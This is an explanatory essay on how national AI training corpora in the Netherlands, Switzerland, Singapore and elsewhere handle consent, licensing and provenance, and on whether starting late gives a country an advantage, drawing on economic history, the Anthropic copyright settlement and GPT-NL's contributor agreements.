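# Consent, licensing and provenance in new national AI training corpora: does a late start help?

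## What is a national training corpus, and what does provenance mean in one?

A corpus is a large digital collection of text or recorded speech. AI developers use corpora to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A national training corpus is one that a state backs, usually with money, so that developers can train AI models in the country's languages. The Netherlands, Switzerland and Singapore, among others, have supported such corpora in the last few years, well after the large American and Chinese companies had built theirs, mostly by copying the open web.

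In a training corpus, provenance is the record of where each item came from, who made it, on what terms the builders obtained it and what they have done to it since. Builders can write this record as they collect (provenance by design) or try to reconstruct it years later, when the source website may be gone and the person who copied it may have changed jobs.

### From corpus to model

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the standard textbook of the field, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", a good model assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". Models learn to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A program has the model guess each word of the corpus in turn. After each guess, it adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers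 that determine its output, to make the actual next word a little more probable. Because the correct answer is already in the text, nobody has to label anything, and almost any text can be used.

A language model learns facts along with grammar. To predict the words that follow "*A Room of One's Own* was written by", it has to associate the book with Virginia Woolf. It learns prejudices the same way. If its training text often includes "the professor said that he", it may come to link professors with men.

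A freshly pretrained model does little except continue text. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity. Developers address this with instruction tuning, which continues the training on a much smaller collection of tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses. Two more stages usually follow. One trains the model to prefer the better of two answers, as ranked by people or another model, and the other rewards it for correct solutions to checkable problems, typically in mathematics. A national corpus is used mainly for pretraining, which uses most of the text.

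Developers measure that bulk in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words because developers train on so much English, while tokens in other languages tend to be smaller pieces. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens, three of them for *Trägheit* ("inertia"). A billion tokens of German therefore hold fewer words than a billion tokens of English, which matters when two national projects compare sizes.

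A national training corpus is called national because of who backs it and what it is for, and most of its text may well be foreign. Large models need trillions of tokens, and the biggest need tens of trillions. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, on over 15 trillion. The first version of Apertus, the Swiss public model, also took 15 trillion, spread over more than 1,000 languages (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). The public part of the Dutch state-funded corpus holds 36.4 billion Dutch tokens, about a four-hundredth of the Apertus total, and its builders add 207 billion tokens of English and 232 billion of computer code (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-NL Public Corpus*). Southeast Asia's SEA-LION, which Singapore's government funds, began with a trillion tokens, of which 13% were in Southeast Asian languages and 64% in English, according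 to a January 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

### Where the text comes from

Crawling, in which a program visits web pages and saves copies, is the cheapest way to fill a corpus. Most developers of open models don't crawl the web themselves but start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes snapshots of the web with billions of pages in each. The result is broad and recent, but it comes with very little documentation: an address, a download date, and perhaps the site's robots.txt file, in which an owner can tell crawlers to stay away. This kind of machine-readable refusal is called an opt-out. Van Oort and colleagues, who looked at the large web collections as possible sources of Dutch text, found their licensing and provenance "often unclear or underspecified".

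Libraries, archives and government offices are another source of text, and their holdings are already catalogued. Of the 36.4 billion Dutch tokens, 14.1 billion are municipal council documents, 2.3 billion are court rulings and 2.4 billion are old books and papers from the national library. But the archival works are at least a century old, some contain a good deal of offensive material, and the team concedes that the public corpus has little recent information about the world.

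Builders can also commission material, by paying or persuading people to speak or write for the corpus. This is the only method in which the author is present to answer questions about permission, home town and dialect. It is also the most expensive way to get a million words, and it is hard to imagine collecting many billions of tokens of speech this way. Most projects mix all three methods, so the quality of their records varies widely within one corpus.

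### Licence, consent, origin and language

Suppose a regional newspaper prints an interview with a retired ferryman, in which the reporter asks questions in the standard language and he answers in the coastal dialect. The team building a national corpus wants the piece because dialect is scarce in print. This raises four separate issues, which people often conflate under a word like "ethical" or "clean".

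The copyright licence covers the article. Depending on the reporter's contract, either she or the publisher owns the right to copy it and can license that right for AI training.

Consent is permission for a stated use. The ferryman agreed to talk to a reporter for a newspaper his neighbours read, but nobody told him that his words could be used to train AI.

For a newspaper article, the record of origin includes the newspaper's name, the date, the page, the reporter, how the text reached the corpus (from the publisher's database, a microfilm scan or a web crawl), and any later changes, such as the removal of names.

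The language description identifies the variety, which can be a dialect, a regional standard or a mixed form. This interview contains two varieties, and a careful description would also note if the reporter had tidied up the answers.

A licence comes from the rights holder, consent from the speaker, a record of origin from whoever handled the file, and a dialect label from someone who knows the dialect, so a text can have any one of these without the others. If the publisher sells its back archive as one text file without dates or bylines, the project has only a licence. If the ferryman brings in an undated cutting and signs a form, the project has his consent, but the article still belongs to the newspaper. A crawler that saves a page with its address and the time of the visit records its origin but obtains no permission. An automatic classifier can label a paragraph as coastal dialect even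 when no other trace of its source remains.

A corpus can therefore have a complete provenance record without any permission to use the material, because the record may show only that nobody asked. Text that is free of copyright can also lack consent. Slovak law, for instance, excludes court decisions from copyright, so a corpus builder needs no licence for them, but a witness whose family quarrel is described at length in a judgment has not agreed to its use.

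Each gap also causes a different problem later. Van Oort and colleagues noticed that a filter for Dutch may score dialect as "less Dutch" and so be more likely to discard it. They checked borderline examples by hand and set the thresholds separately for each collection. Otherwise, the filter might discard the ferryman's interview without anyone knowing.

An owner's objection is hard to act on if the dataset doesn't record where the item came from. The Apertus team practises retroactive filtering, which means that if a site opts out this year, the team also removes copies of its pages collected earlier. That works only where the dataset has kept the page address. Some image datasets keep only the address of the server that hosts the picture, or the name of another dataset, and for these Xu and colleagues note that they cannot check opt-outs by site. Even when addresses survive, they may not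 help much. For MINT-1T, a large public collection of web pages with images, keeping only images from sites in the team's opt-out database would have discarded about 96% of the material. The team instead excluded sites known to have refused, which removed about 2%. Whether that respects the owners depends on how one interprets silence, because nearly all of the collection comes from sites with no recorded preference.

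### Corpora before language models

None of these distinctions is new to linguists. In January 1991, a consortium of publishers, universities and the British Library began the British National Corpus with government money, aiming to collect 100 million words of contemporary British English. Its builders sought permission separately from writers' representatives and from speakers, and the letters survive in the corpus's *BNC Permissions Requests*. They asked publishers for free, worldwide, non-exclusive use of a sample of at most 40,000 words from each title, for as long as copyright lasted. Members of the public received a personal stereo, a yellow booklet for notes, a £25 gift voucher, and a form agreeing to the use of their recorded conversations on condition of anonymity. Only the volunteer had a place to sign, although every conversation included at least one other person. *Public dissemination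 of the British National Corpus*, from the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, credits the publishers with obtaining the texts and managing the rights, Longman with arranging the recordings, and the British Library with looking after the tapes.

Speech made up only about a tenth of the British National Corpus (BNC), because recording and transcribing it cost much more than acquiring text. Although the texts were carefully licensed, the corpus often lacks details about whose language it contains. The *BNC User Reference Guide* lists the author's place of residence as unknown for 65% of the written words and the author's age as unknown for 75%. The compilers recorded such details only where they were easy to find, such as on a dust jacket.

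A planning document of April 1991 already listed artificial intelligence among the likely uses of the corpus. The publishers' letter mentioned research in speech and language technology, but the speakers' consent form referred to "scientific study and publication" by dictionary writers, authors of teaching materials and language researchers. It is doubtful that this covers training a commercial chatbot, which nobody drafting the form in 1991 could have described. Consent given at collection covers only the uses people can imagine at the time, and a project starting in 2026 has the same limit.

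According to the Slovak National Corpus' *About the Department* page, Slovakia's government approved a national corpus by resolution on 13 February 2002, mainly to support dictionary-making. The project is now in its fifth stage, which runs to the end of 2026. It keeps material obtained on different terms in separate collections. According to the Slovak National Corpus' *About corpus and corpus resources*, a text enters the main collection only after its author or copyright holder has agreed to a licence; a separate dialect corpus includes social data about the speakers and the fieldworkers; and the pages that the project downloads automatically from the web form their own corpus. The main collection passed 1.5 billion tokens in its 2018 version, roughly a ten-thousandth of what Apertus used. This figure uses the linguists' definition of a token, which is normally a whole word or punctuation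 mark.

Scale is only part of the reason AI developers did not follow the linguists' example. Dictionary editors need a record of who used a word, where and when, but pretraining works just as well without one.

### Why states want their own

In January 2026, Serbia's head of e-government services announced a national language model and called it an instrument of "state sovereignty". *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) places that ambition in a long tradition of states codifying a language in order to govern in it, and compares what states now spend. Slovakia has given its corpus about €30,000 a year. Estonia spends close to €1 million a year on language resources, and Lithuania almost €10 million. In 2022, Spain set aside €1 billion over five years, openly aiming to dominate AI services in Latin America.

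The worry that governments voice most often is dependence on foreign suppliers. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), some of whom have worked on SEA-LION and Apertus, point out in *Buy versus Build an LLM* that the leading providers fall under other countries' jurisdiction and that data sent to them leaves government networks. In *Sovereign Large Language Models*, a survey written with Ukraine in mind, Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues (2025) collect more practical reasons for building national models. Albania wants help translating the legal texts it needs to join the European Union, and Sweden hopes to ease the load on public offices as its workforce ages.

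Southeast Asian languages made up less than 0.5% of the training data for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. The Carnegie Endowment paper cites a test in which ChatGPT correctly translated 28 of 30 Indonesian sentences into English, but none of 30 English sentences into Sundanese, a language of western Java. That version of ChatGPT is now several generations old, but results like this prompted the regional projects.

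Not all of these motives are reasons to build a corpus. A government that mainly wants control can further train a foreign model with public parameters on local text at a fraction of the cost, as Southeast Asian developers have mostly done. As Lu and colleagues note, the makers of such models seldom disclose the original training data in full, so the country inherits a corpus it cannot inspect. AI Singapore trained the first version of its SEA-LION model from scratch partly because it wanted to be sure of using only copyright-free material. Some people would rather their languages were left out altogether. Kayser-Bril reports fears that a privately developed model fluent in Romani could be used to eavesdrop on Roma and police them more heavily.

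### What the record might be good for

A country that starts now can ask permission to use a text, record its source and describe its dialect while the author, the publisher and the file can still be found. The early builders mostly did not do this, and much of what they skipped can no longer be recovered. It is unclear whether the extra work brings anything beyond a clear conscience and a stronger position in court, and in particular whether it produces a better aligned model.

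Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developers and users intend and avoids harm. Jurafsky and Martin use the word mostly for the training stage that teaches a model to prefer one answer to another and to refuse harmful requests, such as one for help with embezzlement. Data poisoning, in which an outsider plants material in a corpus to change how the resulting model behaves, can also make a model misaligned. Alignment includes how well a model serves the people it is meant for. A Dutch model that writes flawless official prose but treats a regional dialect as spelling mistakes fails some of the people who paid for it, even if it never gives a harmful answer.

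Provenance helps more with some of these than with others. A language description bears fairly directly on fit, since it lets developers see which varieties they lack. A record of origin at least gives an investigator somewhere to start after tampering. The connection with harmful answers is much less obvious. Pretraining works on the wording of a text, which a licence doesn't change, so any benefit has to come from what developers do with the record, such as leaving a source out. Much of the effort to shape a model's conduct also comes later. The Apertus team, for example, trains its model toward a published charter of principles only after pretraining.

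## Does a country that starts late have an advantage?

Economists have argued for more than a century that a country can gain from industrialising late, because it can adopt other countries' best methods without repeating their early mistakes. The case for late national corpora is similar, in that a country can borrow the first AI developers' techniques and improve on their records on consent, licensing and provenance. How far the comparison holds depends on conditions that economists worked out for textiles and steel, and on how much it costs to repair a bad record.

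### Latecomers in economic history

The American economist Thorstein Veblen gave an early version of the argument in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915). Britain had developed machine industry slowly, by trial and error, and picked up wasteful customs on the way. Germany borrowed the machines and left most of the customs behind.

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made this a general theory of how Europe industrialised. He thought Marx was only half right that industrial countries show less developed ones their future. Countries that started late lacked things Britain had, such as private capital and experienced entrepreneurs, and they found substitutes. In Germany large banks supplied the capital, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state took on much of that role. Fishlow's review of the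 book (2003) reduces the theory to four hypotheses, two of which apply easily to AI: success abroad creates political pressure for new institutions at home, and the further behind a country is, the more its state has to intervene. Fishlow also points out that Gerschenkron paid little attention to the interests competing to control such a state, and that countries which started late and failed have only a small place in the theory.

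A national corpus is a substitute in Gerschenkron's sense, something a latecomer uses in place of a resource that earlier countries had. American developers could copy English text from the web. The Dutch team had much less Dutch text online, so it turned to council minutes, court rulings and archives.

Moses Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explained the mechanism through the replacement of old machinery. When a leading country replaces a twenty-year-old machine, it gains twenty years of progress, because the machine was the best available when new. A follower's machine of the same age was already out of date when new, so replacing it brings a bigger gain. Abramovitz tested the idea on 16 countries by ranking them by productivity in 1870 and by growth afterwards. The correlation between the two rankings up to 1979 was −0.97, where −1 would mean that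 the growth ranking exactly reversed the productivity ranking. The pattern did not hold in some shorter periods, with correlations of +0.48 for 1938 to 1950 and −0.13 for 1973 to 1979. All 16 countries were rich by the time he wrote, which biases the test toward successful latecomers.

Abramovitz added a condition he called "social capability", meaning education and the institutions needed to run large enterprises. He argued that a country has the best prospects when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". He admitted that nobody knew how to measure social capability.

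None of this explains why the leader doesn't simply adopt the better method too. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, offered an answer in a model with two countries, Britain and America, and two goods, food and manufactures. Britain starts with long experience in manufacturing and specialises in it, and America grows food. If people spend a share μ of their income on manufactures, with μ above one half, British wages are μ/(1−μ) times American wages. Then a new technology arrives. With equal experience it is better than the old one, but nobody has any experience with it yet, so its productivity, A₂(0), is lower than the productivity A₁ that Britain has reached with the old one. British firms have no reason to switch. American firms pay lower wages, and for them the new technology is profitable as soon as

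A₂(0)/A₁ > (1−μ)/μ.

If μ is 0.6, British wages are one and a half times American wages, so the new technology becomes profitable in America once it is two-thirds as productive as the old one is in Britain. America then gains experience with it and eventually overtakes Britain.

Four conditions have to hold for this to happen, and corpora meet them unevenly.

The new method must look unproductive to experienced producers. This condition fits AI training data well, because a developer who already holds trillions of undocumented tokens has little reason to start again with a smaller, documented collection.

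The new method must also offer large gains in the end. Whether documented text does so is the main open question about national corpora.

For a late start to help, experience with the old method must be of little use in the new one. The analogy with AI is weak here, because removing duplicates, filtering out bad pages and training models require the same skills whether or not the text has a licence. A company with those skills could start recording provenance immediately. Brezis and colleagues also assume that know-how stays within a country because people pass it on in person, but AI developers publish much of theirs as papers and code.

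Finally, for a late start to help, the wage gap between early and late starters must be large. Low wages make it cheaper to record and transcribe speech, which favours Indonesia over Switzerland. For written text, the nearest equivalent to a wage gap is that a country without a corpus loses little by collecting slowly.

A more recent essay, *Against Comparative Advantage*, by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, uses South Korean steel to apply the latecomer case to AI. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, since it lacked iron ore and skilled workers and had a competitor nearby, Japan's Nippon Steel. By 1985 the Korean firm POSCO was producing steel more cheaply than Nippon Steel. The essay proposes that middle-sized countries build models as a fallback in case they lose access to American ones. POSCO shows that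 a forecast based on present strengths can be wrong, but one success is little evidence of how often such investments succeed.

### The argument applied to corpora

Applied to corpora, the latecomer argument has five premises:

1. The developers who built the early corpora mostly did not record permission, source and language variety.
2. Recording these costs little at the moment of collection, while restoring them later costs much more or is impossible.
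3. A country that has not yet built its corpus can record them for a large part of it.
4. The records are worth having, because they improve the model or protect the project.
5. What the country loses by starting late is worth less than the records.

Researchers have measured the first premise directly. Several studies and one lawsuit support the second, though none was intended to test it. The third and fifth are inferences from economic history. Gerschenkron and his successors wrote about factories, and *Against Comparative Advantage* discusses AI models but not their training data. The fourth depends on how models trained on such data perform and behave, which cannot be inferred from economic history.

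### Missing and wrong licences

The best measurement of the licensing and source information that early builders left out comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators. Most were the smaller collections that developers use after pretraining. On the popular sites where people download such datasets, more than 70% of entries listed no licence. Where sites did list one, the error rate was above 50%.

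The team then searched for the missing licences by hand and reduced the share of datasets without one to about 30%. So more than half of the missing licences existed, but the hosting sites had not passed them on. An uploader can copy a licence into a form in a minute, while finding it years later took specialists. These datasets were small and had identifiable makers, so their licences were easier to trace than those in a crawl of millions of websites would be. Even a correct licence on a dataset doesn't prove that its compiler had the right to the underlying texts.

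Baack et al., in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, list incomplete and unreliable metadata among the main obstacles to training on openly licensed text, along with the cost of digitising paper documents. They note that AI developers often cite the threat of lawsuits as a reason to disclose less about their data. A company that collected text without permission therefore has a motive to keep poor records. A project that asked permission first has less reason to hide its sources, which may be the most solid advantage of a fresh start.

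### The Anthropic settlement

In July 2026 a federal judge in California gave final approval to the largest copyright settlement on record. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, will pay $1.5 billion for downloading books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains that an earlier ruling in the case allows companies to train on copyrighted books they acquired legally. The payment is therefore for how Anthropic obtained the books. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), Anthropic told the court that no part of either library was in the training corpus of any model it has released commercially.

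Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that authors and publishers claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books. After $122 million in fees, expenses and reserves, the payment is about $3,127 per claimed book, roughly a hundred times the price of a hardback. Several appeals followed, mostly over lawyers' fees. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website announced a first round of payments, about 70% of each award, for the week of November 23.

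Anthropic knew where its files came from, so missing records did not cause this settlement. Any developer can avoid such a bill by staying away from pirate libraries, whether it starts early or late and whether or not it documents anything else. Provenance mattered more afterwards, when the settlement's administrators had to find out who owned each book. The Authors Guild reports that they collected addresses from writers' organisations and more than 170 publishers, sent notices to nearly 595,000 potential claimants, and reached the owners of 99.5% of the books.

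The court set aside $18.2 million for administration, about $38 per eligible book. That overstates the cost of tracing owners, because it also covers processing claims and sending payments. But the owners of these books are unusually easy to trace, because the settlement covered only titles with a registered copyright, whereas no public register lists the authors of web pages.

### How 2.76 billion tokens became 37 million words

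Some web pages state their terms, and the Dutch project tried to recover those terms from old crawls. Many websites use Creative Commons licences, which are standard permissions that anyone can attach to their own work. Van Oort and colleagues built the Common Crawl Creative Commons Corpus, or C5, with the Dutch Language Institute and KU Leuven. Their program searches the code of each saved page for a licence and records where it appears, for example in the hidden metadata, the footer or the body text. It also records whether several licences on the same page conflict. In seven Common Crawl snapshots, it found 2.76 billion tokens of Dutch on pages with some Creative Commons licence.

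Only roughly 1.5% of this text reached the training corpus, which was 37 million words, or about 40 million tokens. The team wanted no false positives, so it grouped pages by website and kept only sites under licences that allow commercial use without further conditions. It then kept only pages with the licence in the header or footer, where it is more likely to apply to the whole site. Finally, staff checked by hand the sites that still had more than 250,000 words, and dropped every site whose licence they had not confirmed.

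Many of the licences lost in the 98.5% drop were genuine but ineligible. Wikipedia's, for example, requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms, which the project avoids. Other pages were on sites too small for anybody to check. Repetition is a third cause, because C5 keeps duplicates and a page that stayed online could appear in all seven snapshots. Van Oort and colleagues don't say how much each cause contributed, but even if every page had appeared seven times, removing the repeats would have left about 390 million tokens, ten times what survived. Licences and unchecked sites must therefore explain a good part of the loss.

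Some licences were misleading, though. A program may find a Creative Commons notice in a footer when the notice applies only to the icons on the page. A person can spot this in a minute, but the check takes as long for a site of 300 words as for one of 300,000, so the team checked only the large ones. If each surviving site had more than 250,000 words, the 37 million words came from fewer than 150 sites. A village history society's site or a blog in dialect would have been too small to include, however clear its permission.

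The municipal council documents, which the project obtained by working with the people who maintain them, contain about 350 times as many tokens as it recovered from web licences.

### Why filtering later leaves copies behind

Retroactive filtering has a further weakness, which Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues measured in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025). They studied FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web text from Common Crawl, whose crawler follows only the opt-outs in force on the day of its visit. Applying the opt-outs of January 2025 to the whole collection removed 8% of its tokens.

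They then looked for text from three sites in what remained, counting every document that shared a run of 50 consecutive words with one of them:

| Source of the matching text | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress, a health news site | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites | 0.539% | 0.348% |

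About three-quarters of the New York Times matches survived the filter, which works by web address and so removes the newspaper's own pages but not copies on other sites. When the team read examples, it found that other websites had republished the articles. The Medical Xpress matches were material that the site had itself republished from elsewhere, and most of the Stack Exchange matches were references to other websites. The percentages therefore overstate how much protected text remains, but the New York Times result shows that an owner can refuse and still have its articles in the corpus.

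Better records at collection would have solved only part of this. A crawler that saves a copied article with its address, date and footer licence records the copy accurately, but that record doesn't identify the newspaper that first published the article. To make that connection, a builder has to compare the texts or get the article directly from the publisher. Recording provenance early is more useful when the material comes from someone who knows its history than when a crawler collects it from an unfamiliar website.

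### When recording at the start pays

A simple calculation shows how much the advantage of a late start depends on the material. Let *r* be the extra cost of recording an item's provenance at collection, and *s* the cost of restoring it later. Let *V* be the loss if the record stays missing, for instance because the project has to remove the item and replace it. Let *p* be the chance that anyone ever needs the record, whether to answer an objection, meet a legal demand or study a dialect.

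A project that skipped the record and later needs it will either restore it or accept the loss, whichever is cheaper. Recording at the start therefore pays when

*r* < *p* × min(*s*, *V*).

The figures below are invented for illustration, apart from the $38, which is the administrative reserve per book in the Anthropic settlement.

| Item and record | *r* | *s* | *V* | Recording pays if *p* is above |
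|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page, address and date saved automatically | $0.0001 | impossible | $0.01 | 1% |
| Web page, staff write to the owner | $2 | $5 | $0.01 | never |
| Book, details from the publisher's catalogue | $1 | $38 | $50 | 3% |
| Hour of dialect speech, consent form and questions about the speaker | $15 | impossible | $150 | 10% |

A single web page is worth so little that only an automatic record makes sense, and a sensible builder will drop a doubtful page instead of investigating it, as happened to the small sites in C5. A record for speech costs more, but nobody can reconstruct a speaker's agreement or home village from an anonymous recording, and replacing the recording is expensive.

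The formula leaves out some drawbacks of recording. The project pays *r* now for every item, including those its filters later discard, while any benefit comes years later. It can waste less by saving addresses and dates for everything and doing the expensive work only on text that has passed the filters. A missing opt-out also costs more once developers have trained a model, because deleting a text from the corpus doesn't delete it from the model, and retraining costs far more than one item is worth.

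Premise 3 is the weakest in this respect, because most of a national corpus is text that somebody else collected. The Dutch public corpus has about 520 billion tokens, including English, German and Danish text and computer code. Only about 27 billion of them, or 5%, came directly from archives, courts, councils and others who hold the originals, even though lawful sourcing was one of the project's main aims. For most of the rest, the project relies on earlier collectors' records.

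### What latecomers lose

Since mid-2023, website owners have been blocking AI crawlers at a growing rate. Fan and colleagues cite an audit by Longpre's group, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), for the estimate that this had removed 5 to 7% of the tokens in three widely used web collections by April 2024. Their own estimate for January 2025 is 8%, but it is for a different collection, so the two figures don't establish a trend. The types of site lost matter more than the volume. The 20 sites that lost the most pages were mainly news, science and health publications, and after filtering, the share of news articles fell and the share of personal blogs rose.

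Early developers copied many of these sites before the owners objected. A latecomer could still download the old Common Crawl snapshots, so it loses this text only if it respects refusals that others ignored or never faced. Fan and colleagues found that respecting those refusals had little effect on most tests of general knowledge, though their model was small and their corpus mostly English. A national project can also negotiate with owners who have blocked crawlers. Agreements with Dutch news publishers and other partners gave the Dutch team about 25 billion more tokens, which it doesn't publish.

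AI-written text is a harder problem, and it reverses the usual advantage of a late start. A page saved in 2019 is very unlikely to have been written by a chatbot, but a page saved in 2026 may have been, and its address and licence won't show it. A late crawler must rely on old snapshots for the same assurance. In a language with few websites, a few automatic translation sites could produce a large share of the new text, and a model trained on it would learn other models' mistakes.

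The Dutch corpus labels its machine-made text, which makes up about a fifth of its Dutch tokens. Of these, 6.2 billion are video transcripts translated from English and Spanish, and 1.3 billion are sentences generated from the Wikidata database and paraphrased by a language model. The team admits that the paraphrases are worse than human writing. It excludes text that a model composed freely on a topic, because no one could trace where the facts came from. The labels let a developer who wants only human Dutch remove the machine-made text in minutes, whereas someone who had crawled the same sentences from the web would first have to detect them.

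The settlement may also have raised the price of permission. Bloomsbury, a British publisher, has 14,087 titles on the list and would receive about $21 million, at half of $3,000 each. That money is compensation for past copying, not a licence fee, but publishers who negotiate with a ministry will have seen the figure. At $3,000 a book, the €30,000 a year that Slovakia gives its corpus would cover about a dozen books. Publishers in a small market may well accept less, especially from a public project in their own language, but a late starter negotiates with sellers who know their archives are valuable.

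Most of these problems are worse for small languages. C5 contains only 197 million tokens of West Frisian, which is spoken in the north of the Netherlands. If the same share survived strict checking as for Dutch, fewer than three million would remain, about as much as thirty novels. Longpre and colleagues found that restrictive terms are especially common among datasets in less-resourced languages, so the little data that exists often cannot be used commercially.

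These shortages push a country toward building on a foreign model, which makes its own provenance records less valuable. If a country takes a model that a company trained on 15 trillion tokens and continues the training with 36 billion of its own, its careful records cover about 0.2% of the training text. *Against Comparative Advantage* gives the example of Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, whose Arabic models build on Meta's Llama 2. Training from scratch avoids the problem only if the country can document trillions of tokens itself. The Swiss trained from scratch and have web addresses for much of their text, but they have the owners' permission for very little of it.

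### Which countries and which texts

Whether a late start helps depends more on the kind of material than on the country. The advantage is greatest for speech, because a good record of consent and provenance depends on the speaker being present, and most countries have little older material whose records need repair. It is also strong for publishers' archives and public documents, because the holder already has a catalogue and can pass it on with the text. For general web text, a late start brings almost no benefit. The useful automatic records take every crawler the same effort to collect, and the pages still available to a latecomer are more restricted and more mixed with machine-written ones. For English and computer code, a national project mostly reuses what others have gathered, along with its gaps.

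The countries that gain most from a late start have what Abramovitz called social capability. Here that means a national library with digital holdings, courts and councils that publish their papers, and publishers who can negotiate as a group, all of which the Netherlands has. The Chinese-Australian economist Yang Xiaokai warned in 2002 that latecomers find it easier to copy technology than institutions, and can grow quickly for a while by avoiding reform. A government that copies a crawling pipeline but has nobody to negotiate licences or answer objections would repeat the early developers' mistakes with poorer text. Where a language has many speakers but little writing, as with Sundanese, lower wages make it cheaper to record and transcribe speech, and a project can attach a record of the speaker's consent and dialect to each recording. Whether that happens depends more on funding and trust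 than on when the country starts.

A country that starts late gains by recording provenance from its first day, but it would lose material by delaying further to prepare a better record. Site owners continue to block crawlers, the share of machine-written text on the web is probably growing, and the last fluent speakers of some dialects are old.

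## How do national projects obtain the right to use text?

A library can own and catalogue a book without having the right to let anyone train a model on it. The Dutch national project asks copyright owners for permission first, while the Swiss rely on an exception in copyright law that permits copying until an owner objects. Other governments start with text they wrote themselves, or ask institutions to hand over what they hold. The method largely determines how much text a project gets, whether owners earn anything, and what owners can do if they change their minds.

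### Permission first: the Netherlands

The Dutch public corpus exists to train GPT-NL, a language model that three public organisations have been developing since 2023. TNO, an institute for applied research, leads the work with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. According to TNO's *GPT-NL*, the government's contribution is €13.5 million.

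GPT-NL trains only on text that is out of copyright or whose owner has agreed to its use, either by publishing it under an open licence or by signing a contract with the project. Van Oort and colleagues accept two Creative Commons licences: CC0, under which owners give up all rights, and CC-BY, which lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its maker. For computer code they accept only four widely used types of software licence.

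The GPT-NL team rejects the other Creative Commons licences. NonCommercial licences are unsuitable because GPT-NL will have paying customers. NoDerivatives licences forbid altered versions of a work, and ShareAlike licences require anyone who publishes an altered version to use the same licence. Those two restrictions matter only if a trained model is legally an altered version of its training text, which is unsettled. Researchers have shown that models can reproduce parts of their training text, which is a reason to think it might be, and the team decided to assume that it is.

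That assumption is why GPT-NL excludes Wikipedia, which uses a ShareAlike licence. In *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank, calls the decision "difficult to understand". He considers Dutch Wikipedia easily the most comprehensive body of good Dutch text available, and notes that its licence expressly permits reuse. He cites a 2024 legal analysis by Senftleben and Szkalej, who conclude that the ShareAlike condition does not extend to a model's parameters. If they are right, the Dutch team gave up its best free source to avoid a nonexistent risk. If a court disagreed, though, TNO might have to give away a model it had promised to sell on its contributors' behalf.

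Copyright permission also doesn't settle how to handle people named in a text. In *GPT-NL* (2026), an article by the Dutch privacy organisation Privacy First, the project team says it removes email addresses and telephone numbers, which add little to a model's knowledge, and has built filters for information about public figures. It also published its data protection impact assessment, which analyses the risks to the people whose data it processes. When it generated sentences from Wikidata, the team left out everyone without a Wikipedia page. It thus uses Wikipedia to judge who is a public figure, although it chose not to use Wikipedia's text.

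### The contract with contributors

Much of the recent Dutch text comes from owners who would never have put it under an open licence. According to the trade magazine Computable, the contributor and the developers first agree on terms, under which the contributor remains the owner. They then meet to go through the details and sign a content contributor agreement. The contributor sends the files through a secure link, and the developers remove personal data. In a final conversation, they discuss any remaining points, including whether the contributor wants a seat on the Content Board.

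GPT-NL's Content Board is a consortium of contributors with a say in the model's future. TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) explains that the team wanted an ongoing relationship with contributors rather than a one-time purchase of data, and that it had little money to buy data. Membership is voluntary. The KB, the Dutch national library, has been a member since 2024 and contributed only works that are out of copyright.

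The largest contribution of text to GPT-NL came in July 2025 from NDP Nieuwsmedia, the association of private news publishers. According to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), its members supplied articles from more than 30 national and regional titles. Together with the news agency ANP, they provided over 20 billion tokens, which TNO expected to double the amount of high-quality Dutch text in training. TNO promised technical measures to stop users from extracting the articles from the model, and payment once it releases the model.

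GPT-NL pays publishers nothing in advance, but its published revenue-sharing mechanism gives contributors collectively half of the net licence revenue. Selmar Smit, one of its founders, told Vels (2025), in *Founder GPT-NL*, that other AI companies had agreements with one or two newspapers, while GPT-NL's agreement covered all the major Dutch news organisations. Publishers might have been less receptive to an American company offering a share of future profits.

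### Leaving, and why the model is not open

The team first planned to let contributors join and leave whenever they liked. It dropped this plan because it cannot retrain the model every time someone leaves, and would also have to make sure every customer switched to the new version. TNO doesn't want contributors to feel they are in a "Hotel California", the hotel in the Eagles song that guests can never leave.

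When a contributor withdraws, the project now either takes measures to keep their material from reappearing in the model's output or keeps paying them until it launches a new version of the model. Neither option removes what the model has already learned from the text. The same rules apply to every contributor, and the project publishes them on its website.

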